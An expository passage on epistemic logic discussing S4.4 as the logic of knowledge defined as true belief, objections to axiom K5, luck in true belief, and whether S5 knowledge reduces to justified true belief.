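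For S4.4, we define knowledge as true belief, Kφ ↔ (φ ∧ Bφ). The characteristic axiom of S4.4 follows from this definition. Suppose φ is true and the agent does not know it. Then she does not believe it, and by K5 for belief she believes that she does not believe it. She therefore also believes that she does not know φ. This belief is true, so by the definition it is knowledge.

Halpern and colleagues prove that S4.4 is exactly the logic of knowledge defined as true belief. They see this as a reason to doubt S4.4 and every weaker logic, including S4 and S4.2. These logics allow true belief to fall short of knowledge, as in the barn model, but none of their theorems requires it to. Some authors adopt the definition anyway. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, for example, reads "φ is true and the agent believes φ" as "the agent knows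 φ".

The usual objection to K5 is that it fails when someone does not know φ but believes that she knows it. The objection looks weaker if knowledge is true belief, because K5 can then fail only in this way, and the failure amounts to no more than having a false belief. Halpern and colleagues argue that the objection therefore has no bearing on what distinguishes knowledge from a belief that happens to be true.

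They describe the difference in terms of luck. An agent's true belief in φ is lucky if the logic would have allowed her to believe φ falsely. In KD45, believing a tautology or believing that one believes something involves no luck, but believing that one knows something does. If no belief is ever lucky, then Bφ → φ holds for every φ, and KD45 becomes S5.

Belief can also be defined in terms of knowledge. In S4.4, defining Bφ as ◊Kφ gives all the laws of KD45. Lenzen showed in 1979 that S4.4 with this definition proves the same formulas as KD45 with knowledge defined as true belief.

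Adding justification as a third operator is not enough by itself to define S5 knowledge as justified true belief, which is Plato's definition. Halpern and colleagues prove that S5 knowledge cannot be reduced to belief and justification together if the laws of justification are among those of S5 and no axiom mentions both belief and justification. The definition also needs an account of how justification bears on belief.
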